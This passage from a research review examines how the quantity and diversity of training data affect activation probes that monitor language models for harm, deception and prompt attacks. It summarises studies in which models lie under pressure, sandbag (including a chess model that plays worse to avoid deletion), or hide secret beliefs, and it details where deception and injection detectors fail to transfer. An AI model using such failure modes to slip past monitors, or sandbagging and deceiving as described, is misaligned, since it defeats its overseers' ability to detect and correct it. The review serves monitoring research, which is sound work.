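Larger models need far fewer labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to its error floor, and the 72B model needed only 240. The law with a single B is less accurate, giving about 4,900 and 400 for the same two models. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the error it predicted was typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115. The 7B model actually needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, roughly twice what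 the law predicts, and it never reached 0.10.

Both laws have the same form in the other model families, but the constants differ. On the truth dataset, B ranges from about 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The constants also change for models trained as assistants, which are the models that deployed monitors usually read. On the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe had lower error than the base-model law predicted at every size and label count.

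The main practical use of the laws is to predict a larger model's results from those of smaller ones. Wu and Wei predicted the error of the next model in a family to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also used the laws to predict whether more labels or a larger model would reach a target with less computation, and the predictions were correct in 33 of 45 clear-cut cases. The comparison used parameters times labels as a rough measure of the computation needed to process the training data. It left out the price of producing labels, which could easily determine the better option when humans do the annotation.

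### How much the extra labels helped

The number of labels needed varied widely between tasks. The table shows roughly how many the streaming probe needed on two Qwen2.5 models to reach errors of 0.15 and 0.10 (AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90).

| Dataset | 7B, error 0.15 | 7B, error 0.10 | 72B, error 0.15 | 72B, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 330 | 920 | 36 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 1,400 | 3,000 | 440 | 780 |
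| Prompt injection | 1,600 | 8,200 | 79 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 16,000 | Not reached | 790 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 61,000 | Not reached | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2,800 | 88,000 |

The policy-violation results are the best evidence that adding more examples helps. The content comes from four public moderation datasets with a total of 46 policy clauses, and a random draw of a few thousand examples would include nearly all of those clauses. Increasing the number of labels from 2,800 to 88,000 therefore added more content but almost no new sources or clauses, and it still cut the 72B model's error by a third.

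The benefit also depends on the probe. On the truth dataset, the last-token probe on the 7B model got halfway to its floor with about 100 labels, while the streaming probe needed about 2,100. The streaming probe overtook the last-token probe only at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. This helps reconcile these results with those of Liu and colleagues, who also used simple probes.

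### The sources stayed the same

Wu and Wei did not vary the number of sources, and they built every test set by the same process as the training data. In four of the six datasets, they held out only individual pairs or pieces of content. They tested a jailbreak probe on new requests, but the wrappers around those requests came from the same pool of 261 used in its training data, so the test gives little evidence of how the probe would handle future jailbreak templates.

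The truth and sycophancy datasets have a harder test because whole relations are missing from training. For example, the truth test set includes statements about who married whom, but the training set has none. The results on these datasets are some evidence that more training examples help with new kinds of facts. The shift is still mild, since all the facts come from one database and the sycophancy examples use the same ten user phrasings in training and testing.

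The appendices cover 39 more models, other layers and larger probes, but they don't report results for any probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. Some of these tests would have been easy to run. The jailbreak and general harm datasets share most of their requests, so training a probe on plain requests and testing it on requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts would show whether a million labels of one kind can make up for having none of the other.

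Even within a dataset, adding labels can also add variety. A random draw of 32 jailbreak examples can include at most 32 of the 261 wrappers, while a draw of 10,000 probably includes almost all of them. The early part of that curve therefore reflects both more examples and more wrappers, and only the later part isolates the effect of more examples.

Minimal pairs also remove much of the problem that source diversity is meant to solve. Both examples in a pair have the same origin and format, so a probe gains nothing by recognising the source, as it could in Fomin's collection. Adding a million labels from ordinary datasets could instead teach the probe such shortcuts. A probe trained on enough constructed pairs could still learn to exploit leftover patterns in Claude's writing, such as the uneven use of "never", which would improve its test score without making it any better on requests from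 real users.

The effective-sample-size formula is consistent with these curves, because its ceiling does not apply when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

### Testing on a different source

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) ran a small test of whether extra examples from one source help on another. They were interested in misbehaviour so rare that a developer has only a few examples of it but thousands of normal behaviour. They used spam as a stand-in, training probes on Gemma-2-9b to detect it in emails from the Enron corpus and testing them on other Enron emails and on text messages. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same number of spam emails but 1,750 legitimate ones, so a set with 10 spam emails had 1,760 examples instead of 20.

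With 1 to 10 spam emails, the extra legitimate ones raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on Enron emails but only 0.012 on text messages. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 on emails and fell by 0.031 on text messages. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra examples did not change AUROC on emails, but on text messages they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. This may be because the probes learned more about what ordinary Enron email looks like, which is of little use for text messages.

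These are averages over the five best probe designs, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the text-message results inconclusive. The extra examples were all legitimate emails, so the experiment changed the class balance as well as the number of examples. In a separate experiment, they asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam based on the real examples. On Enron, doubling the spam this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse. On text messages, three- to fivefold increases tended to help, and larger ones gave no consistent benefit.

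In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) report a longer curve. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and tried to predict from the activations whether the final answer would be harmful. A probe scores each token for harmfulness, and a second classifier uses how those scores rise and fall over the text. They trained the second classifier on growing subsets of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and tested it on another, Aegis. AUROC rose steeply up to a few thousand examples and was nearly flat after that.

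Changing the source of the training data helped even after adding more examples had stopped helping. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the second classifier on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix, its average AUROC on Aegis across seven models rose from about 0.82 to 0.90. The same switch lowered its AUROC on WildGuardMix from about 0.96 to 0.92, so the gain on Aegis came from matching the training data to the test data, not simply from using a better dataset.

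This curve, which is flat after a few thousand examples, is not directly comparable to the policy-violation curve, which was still improving at 88,000. The first-stage probe stayed the same throughout, and the second classifier receives only a summary of the probe's scores. A classifier with such limited input would probably level off early on familiar data too, and the size curve covers only Aegis. Large volumes from one source can also help on unseen data, as they did for the probes of Bhandari and colleagues.

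### Whether gains on new sources stop earlier

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) allows a closer comparison, though with at most 590 examples. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction, then tested them on 14 datasets. In one condition, four language models wrote the training conversations from a general description of the concept, with no information about the test data. In another, the training examples were real and came from the same sources as the test data. The table gives the average AUROC for both conditions, with the synthetic figures averaged over the four language models.

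| Concept | Training data | 10 examples | 80 | 170 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Synthetic | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 (590) |
| High stakes | Same sources as test | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 (590) |
| Harmful reply | Synthetic | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 (590) |
| Harmful reply | Same sources as test | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 (170) |
| Follows instruction | Synthetic | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 (590) |
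| Follows instruction | Same sources as test | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 (300) |

For all three concepts, probes trained on synthetic data ended with lower performance on new sources than probes trained on real data, but they did not clearly stop improving sooner. For high-stakes situations, both curves were still rising slowly at the end. For harmful replies, the synthetic curve was flat after 170 examples, but the real examples ran out there, so the curves can't be compared beyond that point. For instruction-following, the synthetic curve rose more slowly, and at 590 examples it was still rising but far below the real-data curve. If anything, the comparison favors the synthetic data, because Checkervarty used real examples from the test sources to decide when to stop training the synthetic-data probes.

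More synthetic data sometimes made probes worse. When the instruction-following probe was trained on conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. Each language model is effectively one source, and a probe may learn more of the patterns specific to that model as the training set grows.

Checkervarty then tested how well different kinds of example substitute for one another, with each kind matching one test dataset. He compared probes trained on all kinds with probes trained without the kind they were tested on. With real examples, leaving out the matching kind preserved 95% of the improvement for high-stakes probes but only 51% for instruction-following probes. A team monitoring for high-stakes situations could probably leave out one kind of conversation and lose little of the improvement, while a team monitoring instruction-following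 would need examples of each way a reply can go wrong.

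## Deception detectors and the choice of training data

Wu and Wei's safety probes improved with more examples from the same source, and Liu and colleagues' truthfulness probes improved with more datasets. Research on deception detection suggests that the choice of training data may matter more than the number of examples or datasets. A deception detector is meant to identify when a language model is saying something it believes to be false. A truthfulness probe is not enough, because a model can be wrong without lying.

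Examples of deception are harder to collect than true and false statements because researchers first have to get a model to lie. They can instruct it to lie, give it a character to play, or put it under pressure. Each method produces a different kind of lie, and a detector trained on one kind often fails on the others.

### Pairs of instructions

Many experiments start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Its training data come from pairs of instructions, one telling a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's response to both, so the two classes differ only in the instruction. They record the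 activations but leave out the last five tokens, so the training data exclude the point where the statement turns out to be true or false.

The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was at least 96%, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%.

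Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, examined which parts of this recipe matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and scored each one on examples from three deception datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among the four factors. The share for a factor is normally

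Σⱼ nⱼ(mⱼ − m)² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − m)²,

where aᵢ is the AUROC of probe i, m is the average over all the probes, and mⱼ is the average over the nⱼ probes that used option j. A factor has a large share if switching between its options moves the average a lot.

| Factor | Share on Gemma 2 9B | Share on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
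| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive, which comes from the instruction, and depend little on what the statements are about. *Rift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small test, with 12 facts per subject. Probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) ranked lies about the other two perfectly. But all the lies followed one template, so the probes may have learned the template.

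Source diversity could still matter despite the 2.5%, because a factor's share depends on how much its options differ, and the sets of facts were much alike. Each had about 200 short statements, and Claude wrote all but one of the sets. The instruction pairs varied much more, from white lies to forged evidence, and included control pairs about harmless behaviour such as joking. If some of the 2,000 probes were trained on the control pairs, which have little to do with deception, their poor scores would have raised the instruction's share further.

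The instruction pair determines what the labels mean, so in this report's terms it is closer to a source than the set of facts is. The experiment therefore shows that changing what the statements are about is a poor way to diversify deception data. It provides no evidence about example count, which was roughly the same in every set.

### One probe or several

A team could look for one instruction pair that works for every threat or choose a different pair for each. Natarajan and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten deception datasets. The original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, had an average of 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797.

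The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Training on a pair that contrasted inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods raised it to 0.697. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answers truthfully about software problems with the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth correctly classified it as honest.

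Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, write instruction pairs for those kinds, and test the probes on matching scenarios. Ying and colleagues favour maximum diversity instead.

The figure of 0.797 is optimistic, because the score of the best of many probes picked on the test data partly reflects luck. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and found that the best probe on one half also came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the original probe on 12 of these sets but ranked among the top three on only eight. Matching the probe to the threat therefore helps, but a team cannot rely on it to find the best probe.

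Even with perfect matching, probes performed well below those trained on part of each test dataset, which had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The study did not test a probe trained on many instruction pairs at once, a comparison that matters for choosing between matching and diversity.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to that comparison. They trained probes on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues' study and tested them on lies that models told in response to 64 prompts. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

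Cooney and colleagues also tried a different kind of training example, which helped more in one of their tests. They instructed models to be honest or to lie, asked which country a famous city is in, and then asked "did you lie?" They trained a probe on the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. The training questions covered only this narrow topic, but the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told models to use a secret belief about the user's gender and deny having it. The original design was near chance on the same test.

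Both probes did worse on models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The follow-up probe's score fell from 0.81 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.65, and the original's fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a varied collection of such models, but have not yet tried this.

### More examples of one kind of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) can be used to test the effect of example count directly. It contains lies and honest replies from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in six settings, and earlier detectors performed near chance in many of these settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that detectors worked best on early layers for some datasets and on late layers for others, and concluded that any single detector is fundamentally limited.

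In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on 100 to 3,000 transcripts from one setting of Liars' Bench, in which a system prompt instructs the model to lie about whether a statement is true. They then tested the probes on three other settings. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In the second, it gives such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

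With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. As the number of training transcripts grew, AUROC on new kinds of lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while AUROC on the familiar kind kept rising. The average decline was small, between 0.015 and 0.028 depending on the layers available, and AUROC improved for two combinations of model and lie type. But when the lie was a changed answer to a harmful user, probes on Llama and Mistral ended at 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

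Goyal and colleagues suggest that training on more data makes the probe fit more closely to features of the training setting, such as the presence of an instruction to lie. Two results support this explanation. On Llama, the probe transferred best to the setting whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. Probes given only the text and eight numbers summarising the model's output probabilities, which offer less to overfit, showed no comparable decline.

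Repetition may also have contributed to the decline. The transcripts for each model covered only about 450 statements, of which 70% (about 315) were available for training. A random draw of 560 transcripts would already include most of these, so the next 2,440 mainly added new replies about the same statements. Adding examples from one source does not always cause a decline, since the probes of Bhandari and colleagues improved with more of them.

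### Lies from the models themselves

Another explanation for poor transfer is that the model did not generate the lies used to train the detector. In the instruction-pair method, researchers supply the model's response, so the model never chooses to lie. Researchers call such data "off-policy" and call responses that the model generates itself "on-policy". A detector trained on supplied text might learn how a model represents an instruction or someone else's sentence and miss what happens when the model deceives.

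*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, tested this explanation. The researchers elicited lies in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They first asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case using the correct answer. In one setting, a chess model that faces deletion for playing too well chooses a worse move and then defends it. In another, a model picks a wrong answer because it is marked with a star, then explains its choice without mentioning the star.

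The detectors were fine-tuned language models, not probes. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely above what the same models achieved when asked without fine-tuning.

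Detectors trained on one type of lie failed to generalise to the others, and combining types did not help. Most of the performance gain came from the first 400 examples, and it did not carry over to new types. Transfer mostly followed surface similarity. For example, training on lies in which models denied one kind of ability worked well on chess sandbagging, where models also understate their ability, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

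This is strong evidence that on-policy lies are not enough for generalisation, but problems with the labels limit what we can conclude about diversity. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, and 46% of those for one form of sycophancy. Some responses labelled as lies may instead be confusion, a reflex or a sincere change of belief while the model plays a role. If so, the lie types do not share one definition of lying, and adding more of them cannot teach a detector what they have in common. Label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies without fine-tuning.

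Whether a detector is trained on the model's own lies can still matter a great deal when it creates a mismatch between the training data and the responses the detector reviews. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that flag suspicious responses for review by expensive, trustworthy annotators, whose preferences then train a reward model. Matching the training data to the reviewed responses mattered more than who wrote the lies. At high recall, a probe trained on prewritten responses flagged more than half of the truthful responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself. False positives were low when both the training data and the reviewed responses were prewritten. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they were also low when the model wrote both, up to a recall of 90%.

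FAR.AI, which did this work, also trained probes on other datasets and applied them to DolusChat, the dataset for the main task. The table shows the share of truthful responses that each probe flagged with its threshold set to catch 90% of lies.

| Training dataset | Examples in dataset | False positives, Llama | False positives, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 65,000 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 1,000 | 3.7% | 43–67% |
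| TrueFalseFacts | 612 | 14% | Not tested |

The probe trained on another dataset caught as many lies, but on Qwen it would have sent roughly half of all honest responses to the expensive annotators. DolusChat is also by far the largest dataset, so size could explain part of its advantage. Size is less likely to explain the gap between MASK and TrueFalseFacts, which have similar numbers of examples, or the failure on self-written responses, where the prewritten training set was larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to invest in diverse, representative detector data and, above all, to match it to the data under review. Their experiments support the advice on matching, but the advice on diversity goes beyond what they tested, because they did not train a probe on a mixture of datasets.

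### Varying the style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for variety. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions and instructions to answer honestly or falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but failed when the style changed.

Paper Notes' summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists eight styles, including pirate speech, slang, poetry and sarcasm. Across these styles, the probes' average AUROC was 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, AUROC rose to 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger one. Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data were too narrow, not because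 a linear probe is too simple or because larger models hide deception better.

These styles count as augmentation rather than new sources, because the questions, the method of eliciting lies and the labelling rule all stayed the same. But the effective sample size depends on the feature. The four added styles raise it from one to five for style and leave it at one for the difference between lying under instruction and lying under pressure. This would explain why style augmentation worked so well on new styles, and it gives no reason to expect the same on new kinds of lies. Kumar's ordinary probes also transferred poorly between datasets, and choosing a better layer did not fix this.

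The added styles presumably also made the training set larger, but size is unlikely to explain the gain. The probes already ranked ordinary text almost perfectly, so more of it would have improved them little. Whether the probes were detecting lies at all is less clear. According to Paper Notes, the models answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, so a case was labelled deceptive if the model was told to lie, even when it did not obey.

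### Signals that a probe leaves unused

A deception probe can rank examples in the wrong order when its test data differ in format from its training data. The role-play data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consist of free-form dialogues, while their sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers. On five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the role-play data had AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive answers. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging data to know to reverse them. The change of format is a plausible cause of the inversion, though the kind of deception changed as well.

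A probe can fail in this way even if its training data contain a signal that would transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using probes trained on 231 role-play examples. They used principal component analysis to break the activations into directions, ordered by how much the training examples vary along each one. They then built up a subset of the first 100 directions, each time adding the one that most improved the probe's AUROC on labelled examples from a new dataset. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play examples and tested the final probe on other examples from the new dataset.

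| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, about 15 directions chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play, 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

When restricted to the right directions, a probe trained on one small source performed nearly as well as one trained on the target. Ordinary probe training did not identify those directions. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the directions that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily, transfer was about as poor as before. These heavily weighted directions are probably shortcuts, which can't be detected from role-play labels alone.

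A second source could expose them. The labelled target examples did so in the selection step, much as validation examples did when Liu and colleagues chose attention heads. But only five directions were selected for more than one of the three test datasets, so directions selected using a second source may not be the ones needed for a third.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose directions without target data. They showed GPT-5-mini the training examples at each end of a direction and asked how likely the direction was to help detect deception elsewhere. It rated contrasts such as denying something versus giving details higher, and those that seemed tied to particular wording lower. Its selection closed 78% of the gap to the label-based selection on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, where the format differed most. These results come from one layer of one model and one training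 set, but they show that a narrow dataset can support better transfer without adding sources or examples.

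## Prompt-attack and jailbreak detectors trained on many datasets

Large collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections are publicly available, whereas deception researchers have to get models to lie. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, and probes trained on almost all of them still did much worse on a dataset they had not seen. The study gives the most detailed account of how training on many sources can do little to help a classifier on a new one. Fomin did not vary the number of sources, so evidence on the effect of adding or removing them has to come from other experiments.

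### Results on held-out datasets

The collection covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts. The main probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the user's message. The table compares its AUROC under five-fold cross-validation and under LODO, which holds each dataset out of training in turn.

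| Model | Cross-validation | LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gaps range from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation also hides the differences between models: the four scores fall within 0.003 of each other under cross-validation but span 0.091 under LODO. The LODO scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose the layer by its LODO accuracy for the three models other than Llama. About a tenth of the prompts were also exact duplicates shared between benign datasets, so some held-out benign prompts had copies in the training data.

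Results for individual datasets varied far more than these pooled figures, so the average is a poor guide to how the probe will do on a new dataset. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. When Fomin read Llama's activations a few tokens later, at the end of the formatted prompt, detection rose to 65.0% on HarmBench but fell from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, a set of malicious emails.

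Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allow a comparison within a single source. On Jayavibhav, which mixes attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other Jayavibhav prompts and 69.1% when it did not. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The two figures in each pair come from different samples of the dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

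### How a probe can learn the dataset instead of the attack

Suppose a detector is trained on 1,000 short harmful commands from one source, all labelled malicious, and 1,000 office emails from another, all labelled benign. The rule "malicious if it contains a harmful request" labels all 2,000 prompts correctly, but so does the rule "malicious unless it looks like an email", so both score 100% under cross-validation. Adding another million such commands and emails would not help the detector learn the first rule rather than the second. On a third source, containing emails with an attacker's instruction hidden inside, the first rule would catch every attack and the second would catch none.

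Adding more sources of this kind does not have to remove the problem. Take K sources, each with a recognisable style and each wholly malicious or wholly benign. Let yₖ be +1 if source k is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and let sₖ(x) be 1 if prompt x has the style of source k and 0 otherwise. The score

f(x) = y₁s₁(x) + y₂s₂(x) + … + y_K s_K(x)

is positive for every malicious training prompt and negative for every benign one, however large K is. Each new single-class source only adds a term. If a new prompt resembles one of the known styles, it gets that source's label. If it resembles none of them, its score is 0 and provides no information.

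More single-class sources could still help indirectly. Training usually penalises large weights, and using one feature that works for 20 sources can incur a smaller penalty than using 20 separate style features. But this favours the general feature only if the model's activations represent it clearly, and a layer with 4,096 activations, such as those in Llama-3.1-8B, has more than enough dimensions to represent 20 styles separately.

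Adding a source that breaks the link between style and label helps more directly. In the example, malicious emails would make the email rule fail in training. Fomin's collection includes both malicious emails, from LLMail, and benign ones, from the Enron corpus, but a probe could still separate them by smaller differences in layout. Taking malicious and benign prompts from the same source makes them harder to separate this way, and Wu and Wei's minimal pairs are the strictest version of this approach.

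In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran experiments close to the two-source example, training each probe on one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was at least 98.8% on every model. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the probes caught only 29.0% of HarmBench when the malicious training data came from BeaverTailsEval, and 7.5% when it came from ForbiddenQuestions.

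To find out what such probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A request for instructions to make a weapon might become a request for instructions to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were responding largely to how the malicious datasets phrase their requests. High accuracy on familiar sources requires little more than counting words and short phrases, since a simple classifier that does this also scored above 95% on most pairs of datasets.

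Fomin's LODO probes, trained on 16 datasets, detected 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. On the same model, the best two-source probe from Wang and colleagues detected 29.0% and 41.7%. Some of the difference may come from diversity, but Fomin also used many more examples and a different type of classifier, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity.

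### Looking for shortcuts inside the probes

Fomin tested whether a separate classifier could identify an example's source dataset from the activations. It was right 89.1% of the time using final-layer activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 6% by chance. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept. These results show that a probe could use the dataset as a shortcut, but they don't establish that it does so.

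Fomin then measured how much a probe's weights depend on any one dataset. The "retention" of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is removed, the feature's retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights are shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama it would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

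A feature can also have low retention because it detects a real attack that only one dataset contains. Eleven of the 14 features on Llama depended on three wholly malicious datasets, and six depended on Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects password extraction would lose much of its weight without Mosscap. Low retention therefore doesn't show whether a feature detects such an attack or a quirk of one dataset.

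Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The table shows how much each one changed the overall LODO score.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations from which a second network can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
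| Weight examples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of these came close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, but removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The likely reason is that information about the dataset and the attack overlaps. When a dataset contains only one kind of attack, the features that identify the dataset include those that identify the attack, so reweighting the same data cannot fully separate them.

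Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only about 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Accuracy was also 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. Recognising one of these datasets doesn't reveal the label, so single-class sources can't be the whole explanation for the gap. Recurring templates within a dataset and disagreements between datasets about what counts as malicious could contribute.

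### Removing related datasets and adding new ones

Fomin also withheld all the datasets in an attack category at once. The effect was large for harmful requests, a category with only two datasets, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts). Accuracy averaged 71.1% when one of them stayed in the training data and 44.6% when neither did, so removing less than 1% of the training examples lowered accuracy by more than 26 points. This is strong evidence that a small, closely related source can matter more than tens of thousands of other examples.

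This does not happen in every category. Withholding all the jailbreak datasets instead of one at a time lowered accuracy by only one point, and the drop was even smaller for indirect prompt injections, which attackers hide in material the model reads. For LLMail, removing the other two indirect-injection datasets improved detection by 9.9 points, even though it cut about 16,000 examples from the training set. Training on one dataset can evidently make a probe worse at detecting attacks in another dataset from the same category.

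*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a later study by the same company, provides a rough test of adding sources. It uses linear probes trained on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. These are Fomin's original 18 datasets and 11 new ones, eight of which are benign and cover areas such as coding, customer support and tool use. The table compares LODO accuracy on datasets that both studies held out.

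| Held-out dataset | Contents | 18-dataset collection | 29-dataset collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| LLMail | Malicious emails | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| BIPIA | Attacks in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 40.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Enron | Benign emails | 82.6% | 74.5% |
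| OpenOrca | Benign instructions | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| Average of all 17 shared datasets | | 80.6% | 78.0% |

With the larger collection, which had more sources and more examples, accuracy rose on nine of the 17 shared datasets, fell on eight, and fell slightly on average. The studies trained their probes differently and drew somewhat different samples from a few datasets, which could explain part of the large drop on OpenOrca. Still, the comparison gives no sign that 11 more datasets made the probe more robust overall.

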